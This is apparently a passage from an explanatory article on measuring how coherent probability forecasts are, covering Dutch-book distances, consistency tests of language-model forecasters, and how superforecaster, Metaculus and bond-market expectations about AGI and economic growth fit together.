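A trader who finds a Dutch book can double every stake and double the profit, so without a limit on stakes the guaranteed profit has no maximum. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test for this reason. With a limit, the profit becomes a measure, and De Bona and Finger show that two natural limits reproduce two of the distances in the table. If all the stakes together come to at most $1, the best guaranteed profit equals the largest single change. If each stake separately is at most $1, it equals the total change. The Dutch book on the two deadlines made at least $5 from two $100 tickets, which is 2.5 cents per dollar of total stake, or 5 cents when each stake is $1. (For conditional forecasts, the match is with Potyka's version of the distances.)

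Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the version with a limit on total stakes. Number the forecasts i = 1 to n and the worlds j = 1 to m. Let p_i be the forecast for event i, let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in world j and 0 if it doesn't, and let b_i be the trader's stake on event i, negative for a bet against it. Their result is:

max over b of min over j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) = min over π of max over i of |Σ_j M_ij π_j − p_i|

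The left side is the profit the trader can guarantee with stakes satisfying Σ|b_i| ≤ 1. The right side is the largest-change distance, where π can be any distribution over the worlds.

The guaranteed profit can't exceed the distance. Suppose some coherent set lies within 2 points of every forecast. If the probabilities in that set were the true ones, each ticket's average payout would be within 2 cents of its price, so a trader with $1 of stakes would make at most 2 cents on average. A profit guaranteed in every world can't exceed the average over worlds, so it is also at most 2 cents.

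The other direction follows from a game in which an opponent chooses the distribution and the trader chooses the stakes. If the trader moves second, the best reply is to put the whole dollar on the event whose forecast is furthest from its probability under that distribution. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes this largest gap as small as possible, and the trader earns exactly the distance on average. By the minimax theorem, the trader can do equally well by moving first. The stakes chosen this way earn at least the distance on average against every distribution, including one that puts all its probability on a single world, so they earn at least the distance in every world.

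Andrews and Sarkar's example concerns a share's return on the next day, divided by its usual daily variation and written z. A language model gave these probabilities in separate sessions:

| Event | Stated | Trade | Nearest coherent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| z from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a third of a ticket | 0.4111 |
| z from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a third of a ticket | 0.3944 |
| z from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a third of a ticket | 0.8056 |

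The first two events are exclusive and together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's, 0.8167. They add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. The trader pays a third of 0.7833, or 0.2611, for the two tickets and receives a third of 0.8167, or 0.2722, for the one sold. If z lands between −1 and 1, one of the bought tickets pays a third of a dollar and the trader owes a third of a dollar on the ticket sold. If z lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. Either way the trader keeps 0.0111, a third of 0.0334. The repair spreads the 0.0334 equally over the three forecasts, moving each by 0.0111, so the distance equals the profit.

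### Fifteen models betting on share prices

Andrews and Sarkar chose 100 pairs of a company and a date between August and December 2025. They showed each model the previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Each model answered one question per session without access to its other answers, so the design resembles a platform where every question has its own page and crowd.

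The main model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released before the earliest date, so its training data could not contain the outcomes. The average guaranteed profit from betting against its forecasts was 0.0021 per dollar staked, so shifting each forecast by about 0.2 percentage points would on average have made them coherent. The profit reached 1% in only 6 of the 100 cases. Rounding could have produced a profit of at most 0.00005, so it explains almost none of the average profit.

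Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from that 0.0021 to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, whose forecasts were 20 points from coherent. The newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. But some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would inflate their measured accuracy.

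Small changes to the prompt greatly affected how coherent GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were. They became much less coherent when the prompt told it to count how many past returns fell in each range and then adjust, but more coherent when the prompt supplied the counts. Adding that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning also made them less coherent. Asking all 14 questions in one session brought the profit almost to zero, so the model can evidently make its numbers fit when it sees them together, as a careful forecaster can.

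The average profit rose by a further 0.0024 when Andrews and Sarkar added events about two shares at once, such as "share A rises a lot and share B falls a little", to the events for each share alone. Adding events can never lower this measure, so some increase was to be expected. They therefore ran another comparison with exactly eight events in every set. Each set had the four ranges for one share and four combinations with the other share. In a "linked" set, the four combinations covered every way in which share A could land in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to the forecast for that range. In a "dispersed" set, each combination belonged to a different range, so this equation didn't arise. The average profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

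This shows that the number of questions is a poor guide to how strict a test is. It is weaker evidence that linked questions make a model reason worse. A model that answers one question per session has no information about whether the answer will go into a linked or a dispersed set. The linked sets contain one more equation that the answers can break.

### Ten checks on small groups

Andrews and Sarkar could list every possible world because they had designed the events. Questions about politics or technology don't come with such a list. The alternative is to write small groups of questions so that the logical links between them are known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this approach to forecasting, chess and legal judgments. GPT-4's forecasts of sporting records, for instance, did not improve steadily from year to year.

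*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* extended this to ten checks. It started from 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles, all with known answers. GPT-4o combined these into groups, for example P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q". Another step scored 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check, to avoid unrelated pairs such as SpaceX's valuation and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A last step rejected groups whose resolution criteria didn't have the intended logical relation. The forecaster answered each question separately.

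For each check, the table gives the rule, the share of groups on which OpenAI's o1-mini broke it by more than the paper's tolerance, and the correlation across forecasters between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini broke it (platform questions) | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
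|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same forecast | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | An implied event is at least as probable | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P + Q = "both" + "either" | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "Both" lies within the bounds set by P and Q | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "Either" lies within the bounds set by P and Q | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
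| But | "Either" = P + "Q without P" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = "both" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P × (Q given P) × (R given P and Q) = "all three" | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | The law of total probability | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

To put these violations on one scale, the paper imagines a trader facing a market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which others can trade. The market maker starts at the forecaster's probabilities and moves its prices as the trader buys and sells. Moving a price from p to p′ earns the trader log p′ − log p dollars if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Since prices move against the trader, the profit has a ceiling and needs no separate limit on stakes. For a forecast p of an event and q of its negation, the best guaranteed profit is:

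−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

At 50% and 60% this comes to about one cent, and the paper counts anything of one cent or more as a violation. The pair at 89% and 1% also misses 100% by ten points, so the distances in the earlier table are the same for both pairs. The market-maker formula gives 5.7 cents for the second pair, because a jump from 1% to 11% is a much larger change in odds than one from 50% to 60%. Which measure is better depends on the use. For a forecast of a rare catastrophe, the difference between 1% and 11% may be what matters most, and a measure in percentage points gives it no more weight than the difference between 50% and 60%.

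The conditional check uses a similar formula, which compares the product of the forecasts for P and "Q given P" with the forecast for "both". If the forecasts are 50% for P, 25% for "Q given P" and 5% for "both", the product is 12.5% and the profit is 1.9 cents, nearly twice the tolerance.

The paper also has a metric that allows for noise. It imagines a forecaster who runs a perfect simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster is slightly inconsistent by chance, and a violation counts only if chance would produce one so large less than 1% of the time. For a negation pair the rule is:

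|p + q − 1| / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 ) > 0.129

The pair at 50% and 59% scores 0.128 and passes, while the pair at 50% and 60% scores 0.143 and fails. The paper chose the number 400 so that forecasts would start to fail both metrics at about the same degree of inconsistency, not as an estimate of any forecaster's noise.

Averaged over all ten checks, the noise-tolerant violations correlated with Brier scores at 0.85 on platform questions and 0.66 on news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the trading profit. Better models may simply be better at everything, and error rates on the college part of a general-knowledge exam also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The trading profit is therefore only a slightly better guide to forecasting skill than an ordinary exam, while the noise-tolerant measure is clearly better. These correlations come from at most 15 forecasters,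 all variants of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and the correlation for negation changed sign between the two sets of questions. Only the conditional checks correlated strongly on both sets.

Those models date from 2024. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran the same checks on Qwen3-8B before and after training it to forecast. The training did not reward consistency, yet violations fell by 15% on the trading metric and 4% on the noise-tolerant one. The And check improved by 75% on the trading metric, but consistency on negation got worse. A model can therefore become a better forecaster while becoming less consistent on a rule as simple as negation. The paper on consistency checks found no reliable gain in accuracy from adjusting a model's answers to satisfy particular checks.

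### Where the measures mislead

All these distances depend on which questions were asked. In the example of three events forecast at 50% each, with a 0% chance that any two happen together, each pair passes the And check and has a distance of zero. The six forecasts together are 8.3 points from coherent, because the nearest coherent set lowers each event to 41.7% and raises each pair to 8.3%. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) orders such checks by the size of the groups they cover, ending with a test of all the questions at once. Checking every group up to a fixed size takes a manageable amount of computing, but the full test is NP-complete. Including larger groups can only raise the measured distance or leave it unchanged, so a score of zero on small groups is only a lower bound on the full distance. Two platforms' scores are comparable only if they asked the same questions.

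Noise also inflates the measures. A distance can't be negative, so a forecaster who is coherent on average but varies a little from one answer to the next will always have an average distance above zero. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, deal with this by asking every question twice. They tested Jev, a model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. The sum of its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 100% by 6.4 points on average, about five times what its variation between identical requests would produce. Random variation should also average out over many questions, but Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average, so it leaned towards "yes" whichever label the question named. The physicians' excess was in the same direction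 but much larger.

On the same items, Qwen3.8-27B erred in the opposite direction. When Li and colleagues read its probabilities off the first word of its answer, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they instead asked it to write down a probability, its average miss fell from 29 points to 12. So a model's distance from coherence also depends on how researchers extract its forecasts.

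A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is a good test of the checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* notes that such a forecaster passes negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. By the rules in the table, it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the But check, because 50% is not 50% plus 50%, and both conditional checks, because half of 50% is not 50%. The conditional checks also have the most reliable link to accuracy, perhaps because passing them requires forecasts that respond to the content of the question. The same forecaster is even easier to catch with a list of exclusive outcomes. Three companies at 50% each add up to 150%, which is 16.7 points from coherent.

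Extreme confidence is harder to detect because it can be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%, whose forecasts are coherent on any set of questions. Dragonevskiy found a milder case when training models against a trader that looked for Dutch books. A seven-billion-parameter model reached almost zero measured incoherence, but it also became almost certain of most of its answers. Li and colleagues guard against this by comparing two systems only on questions where the systems give similar probabilities.

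Andrews stresses that the linear program tests everything probability theory implies about the forecasts collected. The pair of 50% for human-level AI by 2040 and 5% for a year of 30% growth passes, with a distance of zero. The pair implies that the probability of such growth given the AI is at most 10%. Someone who finds that absurd can add their own premise about the link to the test as another constraint. Requiring the probability of growth given the AI to be at least 60% puts the pair 15.6 points from coherent, and the nearest repair has the AI at 34.4% and the growth at 20.6%. If the required minimum is 20%, the distance is 4.2 points, and if it is 10%, the distance is zero. The distance then measures disagreement between the crowd and the premise, so anyone who publishes it should publish the premise too.

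## What forecasts of AI arrival and of economic growth imply about each other

A real pair of forecasts has a wider gap than the made-up pair used so far, 50% for human-level AI and 5% for explosive growth. It comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, collected their forecasts about AI and growth. The superforecasters gave a median probability of 74.8% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and a median of 2.75% that, in some year by 2100, real world output would be more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year.

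### The argument in numbered steps

1. AGI will exist by 2100 with a probability of 74.8%.
2. A year of more than 15% world growth will come by 2100 with a probability of 2.75%.
3. AGI and such a year together can't be more probable than such a year from any cause.
4. From 1, 2 and 3, the probability of such a year given AGI is at most 2.75/74.8, or about 3.7%.
5. If AGI arrives by 2100, the probability of such a year by 2100 is higher than 3.7%.
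6. So at least one of 1, 2 and 5 is false.

Step 3 is logic and step 4 is arithmetic. Step 5, the premise linking the two forecasts, assumes little. Even someone who thinks AGI would leave growth below 15% nine times out of ten accepts it, and to keep their AGI forecast they would have to raise their probability of growth reaching 15% to at least 7.5%.

The result does not depend much on Bostrom's judgement either. The superforecasters also gave a median date of 2060 for an AI system that passes a two-hour Turing test and three other tests of knowledge and skill. They therefore gave such a system at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, which makes the ceiling 5.5%.

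The experts' numbers are easier to defend:

| Group | AGI by 2100 | Growth above 15% by 2100 | Ceiling on growth given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 74.8% | 2.75% | 3.7% |
| All experts | 85% | 19% | 22% |
| Domain experts | 87% | 25% | 29% |

Only five domain experts (specialists in the question's own field) stand behind the last row.

The ceiling applies to anyone who adopts both medians as their own forecasts, but not necessarily to the typical superforecaster. Suppose five people give AGI 10%, 20%, 74.8%, 85% and 90%, and the same five, in the same order, give the growth 1%, 2%, 2.75%, 30% and 40%. The medians match the tournament's, but the individual ceilings are 10%, 10%, 3.7%, 35% and 44%, with a median of 10%. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, and finding out how many of them think the growth is so unlikely after AGI would require each person's answers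 to both questions.

### Bringing in a second crowd

The tournament didn't ask how likely the growth would be if AGI arrived, but Matthew Barnett wrote a Metaculus question about this in 2020, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*. In late 2024, its 165 forecasters gave a median probability of 57%, and a mean of 51.7%, that world GDP would grow by at least 30% in a single year within 15 years of human-level AI. By June 2025, Metaculus showed 58% from 174 forecasters.

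The superforecasters gave AGI by 2050 a median of 20.5%. Multiplying that by 57% gives 11.7%, more than four times their 2.75%. The multiplication relies on four premises:

- The AGI that Bostrom would affirm is the human-level AI of the Metaculus question.
- The 57% holds for AI that arrives by 2050, although the Metaculus forecasters gave it for AI arriving at any time.
- A year of 30% growth is also a year more than 15% above every earlier one. This is nearly a matter of logic, but if output fell by 30% and then rose by 30%, it would reach only 91% of its old peak.
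- A superforecaster would accept the Metaculus crowd's view of what follows human-level AI.

The deadlines are compatible, because 15 years after 2050 is still well before 2100. The 11.7% is a minimum, since it leaves out AGI that arrives after 2050. The middle half of the Metaculus conditional forecasts ran from 36% to 75% when the question had 171 forecasters, and even 36% gives 7.4%.

The last premise is the doubtful one. A superforecaster can consistently keep both tournament numbers by giving the growth a probability of at most 13% (2.75/20.5) if AGI arrives by 2050. That forecaster would disagree with the Metaculus crowd about economics. If we insist on the 57%, the nearest repair lowers the AGI forecast to 14.8% and raises the growth forecast to 8.4%, a change of 5.7 points in each.

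The experts' median forecast for AGI by 2050 was 45.5%, or 46% among domain experts, so the same multiplication gives about a 26% chance of the growth. All experts put that chance at 19%, and the domain experts put it at 25%. The domain experts' forecasts therefore fit the Metaculus conditional almost exactly, though there were only five of them, so this could easily be luck.

### What happens when the definition changes

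After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey. It defined AGI by its economic effect, as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour or AI that powered a comparably profound transformation. The institute also asked about "transformative AI", defined as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds 115% of its highest earlier level. In a separate question, it asked about the same growth happening by 2100, without calling it transformative AI.

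| Group | AGI by 2070 | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Ratio | Same growth event by 2100 | Ratio using the 2100 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 13% | 3.8% | 29% | 3% | 23% |
| All experts (58–59) | 25% | 16% | 64% | 10% | 40% |
| Domain experts (23) | 20% | 15% | 75% | 5% | 25% |

The superforecasters' ratio rose from 3.7% to 29%, mostly because their AGI forecast changed. Linear interpolation between their tournament medians for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance of AGI by 2070, compared with 13% under the new definition. The new definition is harder to meet and much closer to the growth event, so a forecaster who expects AGI in this sense should find the growth less surprising. The survey also differed from the tournament in having 78 superforecasters, rather than about 30 per question, and in offering no reward for accuracy.

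The table also contains a contradiction that does not depend on any assumption about AI. Every group's median probability for the growth event was higher by 2070 than by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, as the matching counts suggest, some of them must have contradicted themselves, because the median of coherent forecasts cannot be higher for the earlier deadline. The most likely cause is that the 2070 question called the event "transformative AI", which gave forecasters a reason to expect the growth, much as mentioning an invasion of Poland gave people a reason to expect a diplomatic break in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

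The label affected the domain experts most, whose forecast was 15% with it and 5% without it. Their ratio of 75%, the highest in the table, falls to 25% if we use the forecast made without the label. The choice matters less for the superforecasters, whose survey answers support a ratio of about 23% to 29%.

### Three Metaculus questions checked against one another

Metaculus also has two questions that measure time from the arrival of AGI. In one snapshot of *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), 63 forecasters gave a median of 4.16 years from AGI to the first year in which world output is 25% above every previous year. The middle half of the distribution ran from 1.5 years before AGI to 15 years after. On *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024), 32 forecasters gave a median growth rate of 9.45%, with the middle half between 3.9% and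 23.3%. With the 57%, these make three pairs to check.

The 57% figure and the lag forecast are consistent. A record-setting 30% year is also a 25% year, so the chance that the first 25% year comes no later than 15 years after AGI must be at least 57%, and it is 75% in the lag forecast. However, the crowd gives only 5.7% to a lag of more than 50 years, so some forecasters may have left out the possibility that 25% growth never happens. If they all did, the two are consistent only if they put the chance of 25% growth ever happening at 76% or more.

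The 57% forecast is also consistent with the forecast for the growth rate after five years. Fewer than a quarter of the crowd's scenarios have 30% growth in the fifth year, so more than 32 of the 57 percentage points must come from scenarios with 30% growth only in other years. This is possible if growth is still accelerating ten years after AGI.

**The lag and the growth rate after five years.** These two forecasts seem hard to reconcile. The lag forecast implies a better than even chance that the economy will have had a year of at least 25% growth within five years of AGI. The growth forecast gives less than a one-in-four chance that growth is that high in the fifth year. Together, they imply a more than one-in-four chance that growth reaches 25% and then falls below it by the fifth year. This is logically possible, but few accounts of AGI describe it.

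The two forecasts may be consistent if "average" in the question's title means the average over the five years, since one year at 25% and four at 6% average 9.6%, almost exactly the crowd's median. A forecaster who read the title as asking about growth in the fifth year would have answered a different question. By October 2025, according to the related forecasts listed with Metaculus' *What will be the real world GDP* (2020), the lag had shortened to 3.4 years and the growth rate had slipped to 8.61%, which made the two forecasts slightly less consistent on the fifth-year reading.

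Metaculus forecasters and the superforecasters also disagree directly about growth, a gap that a better definition of AGI could not close. In late 2024, the Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first year with output 30% above every earlier level was March 2051, and they gave a 34% chance to world output doubling within a four-year period before 2050. The superforecasters gave 2.75% to a much milder event with 49 more years to happen.

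### Five replies

Each of these replies supports the superforecasters' pair of forecasts by disputing step 5 of the argument, the claim that growth after AGI is more than 3.7% likely.

The most common reply is that new technology spreads slowly. If no surge can come until 20 years after AGI, only AGI by 2080 counts. A straight line between the superforecasters' medians gives about a 53% chance of that, which raises the ceiling from 3.7% to 5.2%. With a 50-year delay, the ceiling is still only 13%. Slow automation also doesn't guarantee slow growth. In a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, which *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises, reaching full automation over 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year. For the two forecasts to be consistent, permanent bottlenecks would have to stall diffusion before full automation.

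To keep world growth below the 15% threshold, regulation would have to cover nearly all large economies or also slow the fastest-growing ones, and it would have to do so with at least 96% probability if AGI arrives. Cautious countries can hold down the world average at first, but their share of output shrinks as the others grow faster. Suppose countries with half the world's output keep growth to 3% while the rest grow at 20%. World growth starts at 11.5%, but after six years the faster group produces 71% of output and world growth passes 15%.

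Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth includes things people could not previously buy, and that goods can improve greatly while their prices stay the same. Statisticians miss some of this, so life could improve faster than measured output. This is a reasonable defence of the 2.75%, though it requires a great deal of growth to go unmeasured. It doesn't explain the Metaculus crowd's 57%, since that question also concerns measured GDP.

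AI might also cause a catastrophe before anyone records the growth, but the tournament's forecasts limit how much this can explain. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% probability to a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Even if AGI caused every one of those catastrophes and none of them came with a growth surge, the probability of a surge in the remaining AGI worlds would be at most 2.75/65.8, or 4.2%. This explanation matters more for people who think catastrophe is likely. In the discussion of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, which gives a forecasting group's predictions, one contributor recommended another of Barnett's questions, on when world energy use will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. An AI that seized the world's resources might make GDP collapse, but it would still use energy.

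The best-supported reply is that the tournament set too low a bar for AGI. Bostrom could affirm a system that matches people intellectually but is too expensive or unreliable to replace them. The follow-up survey supports this. Taken at face value, the 42% and the 13% for 2070 imply that, if AGI had arrived by then, the superforecasters would see about a 69% chance that there were still no cheap substitutes for human labour. That explains much of the gap between 3.7% and 29%, but not the gap between 29% and the Metaculus 57%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey of economists and other groups, avoids the problem by describing the AI's abilities before asking about growth.

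Track records don't show whether to believe the superforecasters or the domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The first real test of the AGI forecasts is in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, and the domain experts 9%.

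### What bond investors seem to expect

Bond investors form a third population, and unlike the other two they have money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a widely discussed forum post that if these investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher than they are. The argument rests on a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

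r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including for the chance that they die), g is the growth rate, and σ is how much they want to even out their spending over time. If σ is 1, a person who expects to consume 30% more next year values a dollar next year about 23% less than a dollar today (1/1.3 is 0.77), so they lend only at a rate that makes up for this. With σ still at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

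Expected extinction also raises real interest rates. Someone with a 50% chance of dying next year, whose income will otherwise be unchanged, would want to borrow at any real rate below 100%, because they might not live to repay the loan. Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as a gauge of AI expectations because the prospect of either rapid growth or extinction raises interest rates, whereas extinction would make shares worthless and rapid growth has an uncertain effect on their price.

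To allow for uncertainty, they built a model in which transformative AI may arrive in any year. If it does, there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%. They then compared 30-year real rates with and without the AI:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
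| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The 45% row uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's timelines and implies an interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there were no chance of such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors think transformative AI is unlikely for decades, or investors are mistaken and anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise.

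Real rates have risen since the end of 2022. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Beckworth, 2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what expectations of 30% growth would produce. This rate is hard to interpret because it almost exactly matches the model's rate for a world with no prospect of transformative AI, while the rise of 1.15 points since the end of 2022 is about what the model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

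Most of the rise probably has other causes. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows yields on inflation-protected bonds jumping after the American tariffs of April 2025 and again after the start of the war with Iran. AI can also raise rates even if nobody expects explosive growth, because companies borrow heavily to build data centres. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs in the large economies had reached their highest levels in over ten years, while governments and AI companies were selling more bonds.

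The newest figures are for ordinary bonds, whose yields include compensation for inflation. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), the 30-year yield reached 5.69% in early October. Even with inflation included, that is below the 5.9% real rate that the model gives for Cotra's timelines. Strategists at ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and the rest mainly to inflation and government deficits. If the same share applied to the 1.15-point rise since 2022, AI would account for about 0.2 points, less than half the rise the model gives for a 10% chance by 2043.

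### Does expected growth really raise interest rates?

The bond argument also relies on a linking premise, that expecting AI-driven growth raises the rate on safe bonds. The academic version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), supports this premise with data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys of expected inflation in 89. In both datasets, higher real rates went with higher growth. But none of those economies grew at anything close to 30%, so applying the result to AI-driven growth requires a large extrapolation.

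Decker's point about new goods goes against the premise, because people who expect a dollar to buy far better things in 20 years have a reason to save it, and more saving lowers rates. Inequality could also lower rates. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built one model in which rates rise and another in which they fall. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, the prospect of transformative AI pushes one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. In his newer model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. The gains in that model go mainly to people who own risky assets, and the households that set the price of safe bonds don't expect to become richer. Chow and colleagues had answered an earlier form of this objection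 by arguing that the wealthy dominate asset prices and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting almost everyone, but this answer is less convincing for 11% growth.

Direct evidence on how bonds react to AI news also fits poorly with the premise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that moved the Metaculus median for general AI earlier. Under the theory behind the Ramsey rule, bond investors were therefore acting as if growth would be slower or extreme outcomes less likely when forecasters were expecting AGI sooner.

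Another possible reading, which Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that investors see AI as good news for growth and so for the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer and lower their yields. The pattern may also be less general than it looks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median release of a model with downloadable weights. With those releases included, the overall effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

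The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that such spending risks bankruptcy unless the firms expect profits to grow to match. Their managers evidently expect large profit growth, but the profits of five firms could grow enormously without world output growing by 15% in any year.

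Low real rates are still hard to reconcile with the Metaculus forecasts. The platform's median date for general AI is now November 2030, which means a 50% chance that it arrives by then. If it does, the chance of a year of 30% growth by late 2045 is 58%, so the two together give a 29% chance. In Chow and colleagues' model, this would add one to three percentage points to long-term real rates, well above the 0.2 points implied by ING's share. The superforecasters' 2.75% fits bond prices much better, although 30-year bonds provide no evidence about the second half of the century.

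A Metaculus forecaster who accepts both the 29% and the Ramsey rule should therefore expect rates to rise, and can bet on it by selling long-term bonds short. Chow and colleagues stress that this isn't arbitrage. Rates could fall first and force the trader out of the position, and if the AI turned out to be lethal and acted quickly, the trader would have no chance to collect.

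## Designing conditional questions that connect two crowds

The superforecasters and the Metaculus crowd disagree mainly about what follows AGI, but the 2022 tournament never asked its participants about that, so anyone comparing the two crowds has to supply the premise that links their forecasts. Forecasters can supply it themselves by answering a conditional question, in which they give the probability of one event (the child) assuming that another (the parent) happens. Their answer can be scored like any other forecast.

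### Four numbers, one too many

Four forecasts describe a parent question A and a child question B: P(A), P(B given A), P(B given not A) and P(B). By the law of total probability, any three of them determine the fourth, so a platform that collects all four can check whether they are consistent. In the earlier example, the forecasts were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, a 24% chance of a year of 30% growth if it arrives by then, and a 2% chance if it does not. The only coherent forecast for such a year was therefore 13%.

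The conditional forecasts also show differences between forecasters whose unconditional forecasts match. Two forecasters might both give the AI a 50% chance and the growth a 13% chance, but one gives the growth 24% with the AI and 2% without it, while the other thinks the events are unrelated and gives 13% either way.

The same arithmetic can show whether two crowds disagree about AI when their published forecasts alone can't. Suppose the crowd on an AI page gives human-level AI by 2040 a 50% chance, the crowd on a growth page gives the growth a 5% chance, and we ask the growth crowd both conditional questions. If they answer 8% with the AI and 2% without it, their 5% implies a 50% chance of the AI. The crowds then agree about AI, and anyone who thinks the 5% is too low disagrees with the growth crowd about economics. If they instead answer 24% and 2%, their 5% implies only about a 14% chance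 of the AI (3/22), so the crowds disagree about AI itself.

### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus (2023) introduced conditional pairs in February of that year. A user picks one existing yes-or-no question as the parent and another as the child. Forecasters then give two probabilities for the child, one if the parent resolves Yes and one if it resolves No.

In the launch example, the parent was Microsoft's Bing reaching 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child was the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, falling below $1 trillion by 2025. The crowd gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. The two forecasts happen to add up to 100% but don't have to, because they are for the same event in two different situations.

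The unconditional forecast for Alphabet must lie between 44% and 56%. If Bing had a 10% chance, the Alphabet forecast would have to be 45.2%. An unconditional forecast of 60% would contradict the pair of conditional forecasts whatever Bing's chances were. But any number from 44% to 56% is consistent with some forecast for Bing, so the test is weak unless the parent question also has a forecast.

Metaculus later allowed child questions with numeric or date answers, while the parent still had to be a yes-or-no question. The law of total probability then applies at every threshold. A coherent forecaster's unconditional median must lie between the two conditional medians, but it need not equal their weighted average.

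To encourage this kind of forecasting, Metaculus ran the *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that lasted from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024. It presented one new conditional question a week, about 60 in all, and asked forecasters to predict both branches. Scores on a pair depend only on the conditional forecasts, so they don't directly reward forecasters for keeping these consistent with their forecasts for the parent and child questions.

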